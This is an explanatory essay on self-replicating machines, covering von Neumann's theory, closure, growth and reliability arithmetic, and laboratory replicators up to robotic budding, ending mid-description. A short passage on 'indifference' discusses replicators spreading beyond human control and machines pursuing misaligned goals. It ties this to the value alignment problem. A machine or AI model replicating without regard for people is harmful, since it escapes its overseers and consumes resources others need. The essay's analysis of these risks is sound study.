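# Self-replicating machines: whether they exist, what they would need, and whether they could reproduce without regard for humans

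## What a self-replicating machine is and what the worry about it is

A self-replicating machine is a machine that makes working copies of itself, each of which can make further copies. Self-replicating software has existed for decades in the form of computer worms, which copy themselves from one computer to another. Physical machines have only partly achieved this. Laboratory robots have assembled copies of themselves from ready-made modules, and some 3D printers can print many of the parts for another printer. No one has publicly reported building a machine that makes a working copy of itself from raw materials without human help, though living cells do this constantly. *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph on the moon*, which aims to build such a machine, acknowledges that no engineered machine can do this yet. In *The Next Evolution*, part of a history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin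 (2020) called a physical replicator that gathers all its own materials "a distant dream".

*Robotic Self-Replication* (Moses and Chirikjian, 2020) distinguishes two reasons for wanting self-replicating machines. Some researchers hope to understand life by building an artificial version of it, while others see a practical way to turn material from the Moon and Mars into equipment for settling them.

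The idea of a self-replicating machine is older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a mock treatise which argues that machines already reproduce, but with people doing the work for them. Butler noticed that a machine that helps to make machines seldom makes its own kind, so if anything reproduces, it is the whole collection of machines. Taylor and Dorin also find in the novel an image of machines as parasites that benefit from human help without people realising it. The American mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first proposal for a useful replicator. A few years earlier, John von Neumann had shown logically that a machine in a stockroom of parts could assemble a copy of itself. In *Artificial Living Plants*, Moore (1956) thought that nobody would build von Neumann's machine except as a demonstration, and proposed one that would use air, water, soil and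 sunlight. Moore's machine, which nobody has yet built, would stand on the seashore, copy itself, and be harvested for its materials, such as magnesium if it were built mainly of that. Moore guessed that the design would take five or ten years and $50 million to $75 million if chemists could find a short list of materials that simple processes would yield, and decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if they could not.

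### What counts as a copy

A replicator is a system that makes copies of itself that can also make copies. A full replicator is a machine, or a group of machines, that does this from raw materials, with its own energy supply and no human work. A generation is one round of copying, and a second generation exists only when a copy has made a copy. If a robot builds a copy of itself that is too crooked to build anything, there is no second generation.

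A machine can meet these definitions while doing very little itself, because every machine needs something from its environment to copy itself, and a helpful enough environment can do nearly all the work. In 1962 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the deliberately silly example of a yawn, which reproduces provided that there are people around to catch it. Taylor and Dorin retell this in another chapter, *From Idea to Reality*. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called what the surroundings contribute the *Rahmen*, or frame. According to *More Recent Developments*, a further chapter of the same history, the frame includes all the materials, energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts that a replicator needs from outside, together with whatever takes up its output. A replicator is more autonomous if its frame is simpler.

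When someone reports that a robot has reproduced, it matters a great deal what the robot started with. Assembling a copy from finished modules is easiest, because the modules already contain motors, batteries and processors, and the robot only has to find them, line them up and join them. Making the parts is harder, because the robot must turn metal, plastic and silicon into gears, wire, motors and circuits. Each of these needs its own tools, and the copy must have those tools too. Making the materials means digging or filtering them out of the environment and refining them until they are pure enough to use.

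Moore's seashore plant had to do all three. It would get nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air; magnesium, sodium, chlorine, calcium and several other elements from sea water; and silicon and possibly aluminium and iron from the beach. The machine would turn these into wires, solenoids, gears, screws, relays, pipes and tanks, and use those to build another machine. Moore regarded the logic as settled and the electrical and mechanical engineering as a question of time and money. The chemistry worried him most. The plant would need at least a conductor, an insulator and a magnetic material, and if it smelted metal, a lining that could survive the smelter. He advised keeping the list of materials short, using the same apparatus for different purposes at different stages, and accepting an inefficient process wherever it made the machine simpler. An ordinary factory has no reason to accept inefficiency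 for that purpose, because it does not have to build its own equipment.

### Closure

Engineers measure how close a machine is to replicating itself by its closure, the share of what it needs to make a copy that it can supply itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), an encyclopaedic survey of the field, explains this using a factory, which lacks closure for parts if it cannot make every one of its own components. The survey applies the same test to energy and to information, meaning the command and control of every step. It makes sense to state closure separately for parts, energy and control, because a single overall percentage would hide the differences between them.

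An ordinary desktop 3D printer shows why. It builds objects by melting a plastic thread and laying it down in thin layers. It can print many of the brackets, gears and housings of a second printer, but not the motors, circuit board, heating element or steel rods, and the plastic thread comes from a chemical plant. Its closure for parts is therefore partial. Its closure for energy is zero, because it runs off a wall socket. Its closure for control is close to zero. The printer can follow a file unsupervised for some hours, but a person has to choose the file, remove the printed pieces, order the missing ones, assemble the new machine and find out why it jams. A better print head would not increase closure for energy or control. Taylor and Dorin judged in 2020 that printers could not yet produce a complete robot unassisted, including its electronics, actuators (the components that make it move)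 and power source.

Any part the machine cannot make must be supplied from outside. Engineers call these "vitamin parts", according to Freitas and Merkle, after the vitamin C that humans must eat and most other vertebrates make for themselves. Microchips are the most commonly cited example. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips it contains, and a replicator that made its own chips would have to carry and copy that machine too.

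High closure is useful even when it is incomplete. Freitas and Merkle review preliminary studies of manufacturing in space that arrived at 90 to 96 per cent closure for materials, though the factories studied were meant to make other goods, not copies of themselves. At 96 per cent, a lunar factory would need a twenty-fifth of the cargo it would otherwise need from Earth, a large saving for a space agency. But a self-copying factory with 96 per cent closure still could not spread on its own, because copying would stop when deliveries of the other 4 per cent stopped.

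A 1980 NASA study described how to close the gap between what a factory needs and what it can make, by comparing the two and adding a machine for each missing item. This is difficult because each added machine has parts of its own, which may require still more machines. Even a factory that can make every part must also make enough of each, and make it fast enough.

Freitas and Merkle point out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can produce more factories. This is a good argument that an artificial system can reach full closure for parts and energy without breaking any law of nature. It shows less about machines on their own, since people run the factories. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system which makes all of its own structure should be called self-replicating whoever controls it. That is fair as a point about parts, but such a system is not a full replicator in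 the sense used here. The US factory system is also the size of a continent. Their other example, Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars, with nearly every step on one 1,100-acre site, but it never built another complex like itself.

Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as an example of replication without human control. The example is valid but limited, because a virus runs on computers that people have already built and powered, so it doesn't have to make parts or generate electricity.

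A machine with full closure still takes in sunlight and raw material from its surroundings, but it doesn't need anyone to deliver them.

### Why copying matters

Suppose a machine copies itself once a year, and each copy does the same, while a conventional factory makes 100 machines a year, none of which can copy itself.

| Years | Machines descended from one replicator, with the original | Machines the factory has made |
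|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 500 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 3,000 |

The factory is ahead for the first nine years. The replicators pass it in the tenth, and their lead then becomes enormous. Moore used the same arithmetic to answer the objection that an automatic factory would be much simpler to design. He agreed that it would be, but pointed out that it produces at a constant rate.

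Every figure in the first column depends on the doubling time, the time it takes for the number of machines to double. If it were two years instead of one, there would be 32 machines after ten years instead of 1,024. Moore proposed judging every design choice by its effect on the doubling time. He thought a population that doubled in six months or a year would be a great success, while one that doubled no faster than money at compound interest (about fourteen years at 5 per cent) would be a poor investment.

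Machines also break, so Moore subtracted the fraction of each generation that would fail or be destroyed by a hurricane. A population of machines grows only if its reproduction number, the average number of working copies a machine makes in its lifetime, exceeds one. If the average machine makes 0.9 working copies before it wears out, the population eventually dies out, however fast the machines copy themselves.

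Smaller sun-powered machines can also reproduce faster, because the energy needed to make a machine rises with its mass, roughly the cube of its length, while the sunlight it catches rises only with its area. Moore concluded that his plants should be small, or at least very thin, and compared a film of algae, which can double in less than a week, with a sequoia, which may take centuries. Machines crowded on a beach would shade one another, so he gave each new plant wheels or a propeller to move away. But he wrote that no one could let the plants multiply indefinitely, because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents.

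### Indifference

That remark already contains the worry. Moore's plant would cover the beach if nobody stopped it, even though nothing in it is hostile. A machine is indifferent in this sense when its behaviour takes no account of human interests, whether or not it has goals of its own. Malice requires much more of a machine, because it must aim to do harm and so have some grasp of what harms people. The serious literature on replicators is mostly about indifference, while films about robots are mostly about malice. The worry about indifference comes in three forms.

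In one, the replicators are mindless. Taylor and Dorin argue that even very simple physical replicators might threaten humanity's existence if they could evolve, that is, if their copies varied and passed the variations on. Such machines would share no ancestry with any living thing, and if they evolved much faster than organisms do, they might build up their own ecosystem and deprive the existing one of matter, energy and space. Taylor and Dorin compare them to invasive species, which they expect replicators could far outdo. The best-known version of this worry is grey goo, the hypothetical case of microscopic replicators that consume living matter to make more of themselves. Every step of the argument is conditional, and the first requires a machine that can live off its surroundings, which Taylor and Dorin call a distant dream. Designers could also prevent the machines from evolving. Moore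 wanted every generation to work from identical blueprints, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics", but exact copying would not limit the number of machines.

In another form of the worry, the machine pursues a goal that has nothing to do with people, or that they are in the way of. George R. Price, later known for his work on evolutionary theory, published a story about this in 1957, which *From Idea to Reality* summarises. An inventor wants kindly, cooperative robots but cannot specify kindness as an explicit goal, so he gives them simple goals, such as finding fuel and keeping themselves in repair, and lets them work out the rest from experience. They learn to build some of his earlier computers, and they also start torturing and killing one another. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates the difficulty clearly. Taylor and Dorin identify this difficulty with what AI researchers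 now call the value alignment problem, which is how to give a machine goals that match what people want. A machine pursuing a goal in this way may copy itself only as a means, because more machines can do more of whatever the goal requires.

In the remaining form of the worry, the replicators work as their owners intended, and the owners profit while the damage falls on somebody else. Moore briefly anticipated this too. He expected ecologists to object that his plants would compete with natural ones for sunlight and might upset the balance of nature wherever they multiplied. He thought governments would need international controls and an agreed division of areas for production and harvesting. The physicist Freeman Dyson was more hopeful, suggesting in a 1972 remark reprinted by Freitas and Merkle that people might choose to keep self-reproducing machines strictly limited on Earth and have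 corals and oysters collect minerals from the sea more quietly. But this depended on economic needs no longer coming first, and an owner with competitors may not be able to meet that condition. Even an industry that falls short of full replication, making most of its own equipment but still employing people and buying its chips, can crowd a coastline.

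## Theory: what a machine needs in order to copy itself

Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, but in the 1940s there was a respectable reason to think that a machine could not copy itself. A machine that makes another machine seems to need a complete description of its product as well as the equipment to follow that description, so the product should be simpler than its maker, and each later generation simpler still. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it cuts. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann tried to resolve the contradiction by designing, on paper, a machine that could reproduce as organisms do.

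He listed about a dozen kinds of simple part and imagined an unlimited supply of them floating in a large container. A version from the year before had eight kinds, including rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts on receiving a signal, an organ that welds two parts together and one that cuts them apart. The machine floats among the parts and catches, identifies and joins them. *From Idea to Reality* quotes his rule that the parts should be "neither too large nor too small", since starting with whole robots would leave nothing to explain and starting with atoms would turn the problem into chemistry.

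### How the machine uses its description

Von Neumann's machine has three units and a tape. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from loose parts. The copier, B, takes a tape and makes another like it without interpreting what is on it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. The tape carries a description of all three units, written φ(A+B+C). Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the cycle in this order:

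1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows one of the tapes and builds a new A+B+C.
3. The controller attaches the other tape to the new machine and cuts the new machine loose.

The offspring now has the same units and tape as its parent, so it can begin the cycle again. The constructor and the copier can work in either order.

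Von Neumann's tape describes the three units but not itself, because the copier can duplicate the tape directly. The machine uses the same marks twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. If the tape had to describe itself, it would also have to describe that description, and so on, and no finite tape would be long enough.

The trick also works in English:

*Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

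Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the same line again. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. Zhang and colleagues match its parts one by one to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller and tape. Similarly, living cells read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their offspring. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point out that von Neumann distinguished between following instructions and copying them before anyone had discovered the structure of DNA.

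Von Neumann also considered a machine with no tape, which would inspect an object, list its parts and connections, and build another. He thought it simpler to start from a description, because the inspecting machine would have to produce one anyway.

Von Neumann's constructor can build anything that a tape can describe. Freitas and Merkle quote a remark that such universal construction is "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself, and that a constructor that can build a great many things may still be unable to build itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, von Neumann considered bare self-replication trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted machines whose descendants could grow more complicated by inheriting changes to the tape.

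### What the cellular automaton proves and leaves out

Floating parts are hard to reason about exactly, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid instead, and von Neumann moved his machine into what is now called a cellular automaton. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and all the cells change at the same time, following a fixed rule that depends only on a cell and its neighbours. A machine on this grid is a pattern of states. Its constructor extends an arm of cells into blank space and writes a new pattern there. Freitas and Merkle date the first public presentation of this model to lectures at Princeton in March 1953. Von Neumann died before finishing the work, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published it in 1966.

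Even then, nobody had specified every cell of the machine. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version, which he and Renato Nobili made in 1994 with an extended set of rules. Its body takes up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. It needs about 63 billion steps to make a copy, which would take two years on a computer running 1,000 steps a second. Each machine can make only one copy because it does not return to its starting state afterwards. In 2008, William Buckley published a replicator that runs under von Neumann's original 29-state rule.

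This proves that a finite machine, made of simple parts that obey fixed local rules, can produce a complete copy of itself, including the ability to copy. The idea of a self-replicating machine therefore contains no contradiction.

But building a copy is much easier on the grid than in the physical world. Changing a cell's state takes no energy. The arm can turn blank space into any part, so the machine never has to dig, refine or search for materials. The rule never misfires, and nothing wears out. The proof therefore demonstrates closure for control but assumes it for parts and energy. Von Neumann meant to deal with fuel later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. He conceded that by assuming the parts he had left out half the problem, possibly the more important half.

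### How much of the copying the machine does

Sometimes the surroundings do nearly all the copying, as with the people who catch Ashby's yawn. Cellular automata offer purer cases. Under one simple rule, any blank cell next to a filled cell fills up, so every filled cell "reproduces" into its blank neighbours. Another rule, usually credited to the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, sets each cell to 0 if the sum of its four neighbours is even and to 1 if it is odd. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proves that under Fredkin's rule every finite pattern, whether a scribble or a machine, eventually appears in 4 separate copies, then in 16, then in 64, and so on without limit.

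Surroundings can also give even a very capable machine too little help to copy itself. Cotler and colleagues built a one-dimensional world of "heads", small processors that move along a row of cells, reading and writing. A single head can carry out any computation that any computer can. But two heads that come close together both halt, and each head marks the cells it crosses with arrows that halt any other head that reaches them. No head can pass information to another, and Cotler and colleagues prove that no pattern in this world can multiply while remaining active. A head could work out a full description of itself and still be unable to make a second head. Computing power is therefore not enough for a machine to copy itself, because it must also be able to act on whatever will become the copy.

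When copies do appear, someone still has to decide whether the object or its surroundings made them. Doubrovinski, in a preprint dated November 2026, proposes to settle this with algorithmic information, which measures how much one thing determines another by the length of the shortest computer program that turns the one into the other. If a very short program leads from parent to offspring and another leads back, the offspring counts as a copy. An object reproduces itself, on this definition, if it meets four conditions:

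- It produces separate copies without limit.
- It consists of a code and a machine. Most changes to the code reappear in the offspring, while most changes to the machine do not, because the offspring's machine comes from the code.
- A short program can work out the machine from the code.
- If someone removes the machine, the code stops multiplying.

The infection rule fails because the filled cells merge into one growing blob instead of forming separate copies. Fredkin's rule fails because the code goes on multiplying after the machine is gone. Von Neumann's constructor fails on its own. It can build another constructor by following a description of itself, but the new one has no tape, so it can't build another. His copier also fails on its own, because it duplicates any tape but never makes a copier.

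The definition depends on interfering with the object, and Doubrovinski shows why observation alone is not enough. In two hypothetical systems, a machine and its tape turn into two identical pairs, generation after generation. One system builds each new machine from the tape, and the other copies the parent machine directly. As long as nothing goes wrong, the two histories are identical, so no measurement of them can tell the systems apart. But if the first machine is damaged, its offspring are sound in the system that builds from the tape and damaged in the system that copies the parent.

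What the surroundings already contain also matters. Doubrovinski imagines a world that copies an object only if its machine matches a long password. Almost no random machine would match, but the password is already part of the world's rule, so a match is less of an engineering feat than its rarity suggests. The definition therefore measures information relative to the rule.

So far the definition applies only to grid worlds. It remains a conjecture that von Neumann's own machine satisfies it, mainly because a proof would have to show that the machine's descendants never collide. According to the preprint, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, proposed and wrote the definitions and proofs in the part on self-reproduction, so they need independent checking. The basic test is sensible even without the proofs, and it can be tried on hardware. If a robot that joins modules is removed and the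 modules still snap together by magnetism, the robot was not doing much. If its gripper is bent and the next robots have straight ones, the damage has not passed to the copies. Real machines will seldom pass this test perfectly, because a worn tool cuts bad parts and some of the damage carries over.

### Reliability and the reproduction number

In the grid, every step works. If a copy took 1,000 steps, each step instead succeeded only 99.9 per cent of the time, and any failure ruined the copy, the chance of a working copy would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

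The reproduction number is this chance times the number of attempts a machine makes in its lifetime. With two attempts, it is 0.74. A hundred such machines leave about 74 working copies, those leave about 54, and the line dwindles to about five members by the tenth generation and then dies out. With three attempts, the reproduction number is 1.10, and a hundred machines lead to a tenth generation of about 267. The only difference between the two kinds of machine may be that one lasts long enough for a third attempt.

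Even with a reproduction number of 1.10, each generation is on average only a tenth larger than the one before, so the population takes about seven generations to double. Because 1.10 is an average, luck matters a great deal at the start. A single founder fails at all three attempts a quarter of the time, and its line eventually dies out in nearly three cases out of four. To make survival likely, someone would have to start with dozens of machines.

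More steps make things worse very quickly:

| Steps per copy, each 99.9% reliable | Chance that the copy works | Attempts per lifetime needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 3 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 8 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 149 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | about 22,000 |

To keep a 37 per cent chance of success, a machine that needs ten times as many steps must fail a tenth as often at each. This partly explains why full replicators are rare. Joining a few finished modules may take a few dozen operations, while making the modules from ore takes an enormous number. Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could make another as complicated as itself. If placing each part is one step, a machine of a million parts needs a failure rate of about one in a million per step to have that 37 per cent chance.

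Checking for failed steps helps more than making extra attempts. If the 1,000-step machine detects nine failures in ten and repeats those steps successfully, only one step in 10,000 fails and remains uncorrected. The chance of a working copy rises to 90 per cent, and two attempts give a reproduction number of 1.81.

Von Neumann did a similar calculation for the human brain. If a single nerve cell misfiring were fatal, a person could live 60 years only if nerve cells misfired no more than about once in 10²⁰ firings. He doubted that nerve cells were nearly that reliable, and concluded that organisms work around their errors by blocking off damaged regions. The computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it. A self-replicating machine with no engineer nearby would have to keep working despite errors, as organisms do.

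These calculations treat failures as independent. But one blunt drill can spoil every later hole, so a machine may work well for a while and then fail at every attempt.

### Running out of supplied parts

A reliable machine can still run out of the parts it cannot make. If a 1,000 kg machine can make 95 per cent of its parts by mass, each copy needs 50 kg of supplied parts. If suppliers deliver 5,000 kg a year, at most 100 copies can be made a year, however many machines are copying themselves.

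Suppose that the machines never wear out and that each makes one copy a year when it has the parts. One machine becomes 128 after seven years, as it would with full closure. In the eighth year the 128 machines could make 128 copies, but they have parts for only 100. From then on the population no longer grows exponentially but by 100 a year, as it would if an ordinary factory made the machines at that rate. After 20 years there are 1,428 machines, where full closure would have given more than a million.

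If each machine lasts ten years, the population levels off at 1,000. The yearly delivery is then just enough to replace the 100 machines that wear out each year, so the reproduction number falls to one even though nothing is wrong with the machines.

Raising closure to 99 per cent cuts the supplied parts to 10 kg a copy and lifts the ceiling to 500 copies a year. That is five times better, but growth is still linear once the population reaches the ceiling. It can stay exponential only if closure is complete or if the supply itself keeps growing exponentially, in which case the suppliers set the pace. (The von Neumann growth rate, a separate result, concerns how fast a whole economy can expand.)

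Human work limits growth in the same way. If each copy takes 40 hours of a technician's time, two technicians who each work 1,600 hours a year can look after 80 copies a year. In this example, the technicians' time limits growth before the supply of parts does.

### The minimum heat of copying

Physics also sets a lower limit on the heat that a self-copying system must release, though it hardly constrains machines. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012 preprint) starts from the principle that the less likely a process is to run backwards, the more entropy it must produce, usually by giving off heat. A copy that forms quickly and falls apart slowly is very unlikely to turn back into its ingredients, so the minimum heat rises with the speed of copying and the durability of the copy. For the bacterium E. coli, which can divide every 20 minutes and whose protein bonds last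 about 600 years, England estimated that the actual heat is less than three times the minimum. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives the relation between heat and irreversibility by a different route. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) rejects the step from that relation to a limit on growth, arguing that no replicator can both multiply and decay back into its ingredients at fixed rates per head without violating thermodynamics. The dispute makes no practical difference to machines, because their motors and furnaces waste far more heat than the minimum. For a robot that joins 1,000 ready-made modules in an hour, with joints that last ten years, England's formula for the bacterium, applied roughly, gives a minimum of about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, whereas lifting a single one-kilogram module by ten centimetres takes about one joule. Von Neumann noticed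 a similar gap in 1949, when he estimated that a nerve cell uses about 100 billion times the thermodynamic minimum on each yes-or-no decision.

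## Laboratory experiments: what robots have copied so far

Von Neumann imagined his machine floating among loose parts and picking out the ones it needed. Experimenters have built physical versions since the 1950s, and like his, all of them depend on someone else to provide the parts. The experiments differ in how finished the parts were, where the energy came from, who or what controlled the process, how long a copy took, and whether any copy then copied itself.

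### Parts that copy when shaken

The British geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, built the earliest physical replicator in 1957. Freitas and Merkle describe two kinds of tilting block, A and B, cut from plywood or hard rubber and set on a track where they could slide but not pass each other. When someone shakes the track, single blocks bump into each other but don't link. If the track already holds a linked A-B pair, that pair tips the blocks that hit it so that they hook together into more A-B pairs. Starting with a B-A pair produces B-A pairs instead. Each new pair can set off others, so copying can continue until the loose blocks run out.

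The shaking provides the energy, and the shapes of the blocks take the place of a controller. A pair passes on only its orientation, but blocks link up only when a pair is already present, so the pair does cause the copying. Penrose later built a more elaborate version whose units could move in two dimensions. Its seed was two columns held together by two hooks. When a loose column joined the seed, one hook opened, and a blocking device let only one more column join. When that column arrived, the other hook opened and the group of four split in the middle into two pairs. Moore, who had proposed the seashore plant, built a copy of the simplest model and reported in 1962 that it worked reasonably well.

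According to *From Idea to Reality*, the *Montreal Gazette* raised the fear in 1958 that work like Penrose's might lead to an artificial replicator that got out of control. Penrose's own blocks would stop when the shaking stopped.

Homer Jacobson, a chemist in New York, used a model railway in the same year. His "organism" was a pair of cars parked on a siding. The front car carried instructions in machinery inspired by punch cards, and the rear car could detect passing cars and switch the points. Single cars of both kinds circulated on the main line, and the parked pair diverted one of each onto the next siding, where they formed another pair. Every front car already carried the instructions, so the parked pair never had to copy them. Jacobson outlined a version that would, but did not build it. He admitted that living things are complicated arrangements of simple parts, while his models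 were simple arrangements of complicated ones. Nearly every robot built since differs from living things in the same way.

In 2005, Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT returned to random collisions, using blocks that glided with little friction on an air table. Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots*, a blog post about their report in *Nature*, describes how blocks latch together when they happen to collide the right way round, and how an error-correction step then separates any that have joined wrongly. Penrose had prevented most errors by confining his blocks to a track. On an open table, any block can hit any other, so mistakes are bound to happen, but error correction lets the system work despite them.

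### Robots that put robots together

In 2002 and 2003, Jackrit Suthakorn, Andrew Cushing and Gregory Chirikjian at Johns Hopkins University built a robot that found the parts for a copy of itself by following lines painted on the floor. It consisted of a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. Freitas and Merkle list its procedure in 24 steps. The robot follows a blue line until a light sensor detects a part, grips the part, turns until it finds the next line, and carries the part to a silver spot where the new controller sits. Magnets and shaped blocks help the pieces line up, and the robot gives each a final push. After three trips the copy is complete. It switches itself on 20 seconds later, drives to the starting point and begins the same procedure.

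The robot took 135 seconds to make each copy, without anyone steering it. Suthakorn saw slight errors in a few of the more than 20 trials and blamed them on parts that people had put down carelessly. He also reported that all the copies could carry out the procedure themselves. If so, this robot had a second generation more than twenty years ago, which most later robots have not achieved.

The short copying time is misleading because it leaves out the time people take to make four more parts and put them in place. If each robot made a copy every 155 seconds, counting the delay before the copy switches on, one robot would have more than eight million descendants within an hour, given unlimited parts and floor space. In practice, the number of robots can double only as fast as people can make and place the parts.

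The best-known experiment of this kind followed when *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) described robots made of plastic cubes, later known as molecubes. Each cube is about ten centimetres wide and consists of two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal cut, with electromagnets that grip the next cube. A robot is a stack of four. To copy itself, the stack bends over, sets down its top cube, then picks up new cubes and adds them one at a time. The original robot cannot reach over a stack as tall as itself, so the unfinished copy bends to help with its own construction.

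Assembly Magazine gives the copying time as 2.5 minutes. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* explains that every cube contains a microprocessor with step-by-step instructions for the whole process, so the robots need no operator, but they also never have to copy any instructions. According to the Cornell University news release *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the robots draw electricity through contacts in the table and can't replicate unless the experimenters "feed" them more cubes. The caption to the published photographs, which the blogger pmokeefe (2005) reproduced, also mentions people refilling two feeding points.

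Hod Lipson, who led the work, told Live Science that self-replication is a matter of degree, and pointed out that some viruses can reproduce only in very specific environments. He is right that a replicator can depend on its surroundings. But a virus causes its host cell to make the parts of new viruses, while a molecube robot has no effect on whether anyone makes more cubes.

For some purposes, a robot doesn't need to make its own modules. In Assembly Magazine, Zykov gave the example of a robot sent to Mars with spare modules, which it could use to repair itself or to build different robots if the mission changed.

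The Johns Hopkins group instead tried to make the parts simpler. In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Lee and Chirikjian (2007) described a robot that assembles six subsystems into an exact working copy of itself in partly structured surroundings. Eno, Mace and colleagues (2007), in *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control*, presented a robot that uses no computer.

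Removing the computer matters because chips are among the hardest supplied parts to make. Suthakorn, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, had already said he wanted to replace programmable microcontrollers with circuits of individual transistors and a mechanical code. This would suit a machine that had to build its copies from local materials in space. A Johns Hopkins course in 2003 set students a small version of this problem. They had to build a LEGO arm, a control circuit and a program of 10 to 100 bits, and the arm had to still work after being connected to the new circuit and program. An arm that assembled both would copy its own control in hardware, which neither the molecubes nor Jacobson's trains attempted.

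### Frog cells that gather frog cells

The longest measured lines of descent come from an experiment with living material. For *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues took stem cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and left them in salt water. About 3,000 cells at a time stuck together into a ball and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that made the ball swim. The press calls these clusters xenobots, but Blackiston avoids the word as nontechnical (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, *Biological Robots*).

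Kriegman and colleagues put 12 clusters in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. Over 20 hours, the clusters swam around and pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming clusters. A full round, including the time for the offspring to mature, took about a week. When the team left the loose cells alone in a dish, no new clusters formed at any density they tried, so the swimming clusters were needed.

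In four of five trials, copying stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. The team then used a computer program to look for a better shape. It generated random shapes, tested groups of nine in a simulated dish, counted how many generations each shape produced, and repeatedly altered the best ones. It often arrived at a C shape, whose narrow mouth catches loose cells and carries them along. The researchers cut frog tissue into this shape by hand, using a fine hot wire and forceps, and ran three trials. These reached two, three and four generations, with a fungal infection ending the shortest trial.

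The redesign worked, although the samples are small and the team took extra precautions against infection in the two longer trials. The C-shaped clusters did better even at cell densities below the one at which the original balls had managed two generations. The C shape helped because it produced a larger first generation, and across all eight trials the size of that generation correlated closely with the number of generations that followed. But all their descendants were ordinary balls, so if copies have to resemble their parents, the C-shaped clusters did not copy themselves.

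People also moved the offspring to fresh dishes with fresh cells and chose the 12 largest as the next parents. The clusters ran on energy stores that their cells had inherited from the egg, which last 10 to 14 days. Most of the building happened without the parents, because the cells stick together and grow cilia by themselves once something has pushed them into a pile. Kriegman and colleagues point out that the clusters have no obvious equivalent of von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or description.

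They also simulated clusters that would repair electrical circuits while copying themselves, by accidentally pushing wires into place. The number of lamps switched on grew with the square of time, which is faster than a fixed team of robots could manage but much slower than exponential growth. This growth depended on a growing supply of fresh cells. The researchers note that the supply could grow, because a female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day and frogs reproduce too. The frogs would then be the real replicators, since the clusters only assemble copies from cells that frogs produce.

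### Robots that grow and help each other

Lipson's laboratory, now at Columbia University, has continued the work with robots that carry their own batteries. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes motorised bars that lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. The robots grow "by consuming other machines", as the subtitle puts it, only in the sense that they attach bars and use them as limbs.

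In the main demonstration, six bars joined into a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat shape. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with six edges. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, moving about two-thirds faster downhill. The robot grew, but it did not make a second robot.

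Another experiment came closer to copying. A seven-bar robot stood on a raised, slotted platform while a triangle and a star crawled underneath and joined at one corner. The robot lowered its walking stick through the slot and lifted that corner, and the free ends of the star shuffled across until they met the other corners of the triangle. After about ten minutes, the new tetrahedron crawled away. It was one bar short of a copy of the robot that had helped it. It might have picked up a seventh bar, as the tetrahedron in the main demonstration had done, but Wyder and colleagues did not combine the two steps.

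A person controlled all the bars from a keyboard, sometimes by starting prepared sequences of movements. The team needed 61 trials to find an arrangement that worked, and after the last change, three out of ten attempts succeeded. At that success rate, a helper would need at least four attempts in its lifetime to have a reproduction number above one, even if every product were a complete copy and an operator were always available.

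The team also simulated the bars moving at random to see how much of this could happen by chance. In 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each, the flat six-bar shape appeared in 44 per cent of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have appeared with more runs, because an operator had made one on the real course, and that the bars could therefore grow even if they moved randomly. The operator's success shows that the bars can form a tetrahedron, but not how often they would do so by chance before their batteries ran out.

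### Robotic Budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported robots that made complete copies of their own bodies. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots built from a single kind of module: a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" with a pair of rear flippers.

Each module consists of two hollow triangular frames connected by two motorised joints, so it can lie flat or fold up. It contains a battery and a small microcontroller. Five magnets at each end let it attach to either end of any other module, so the parent does not have to turn a spare module round before connecting to it.

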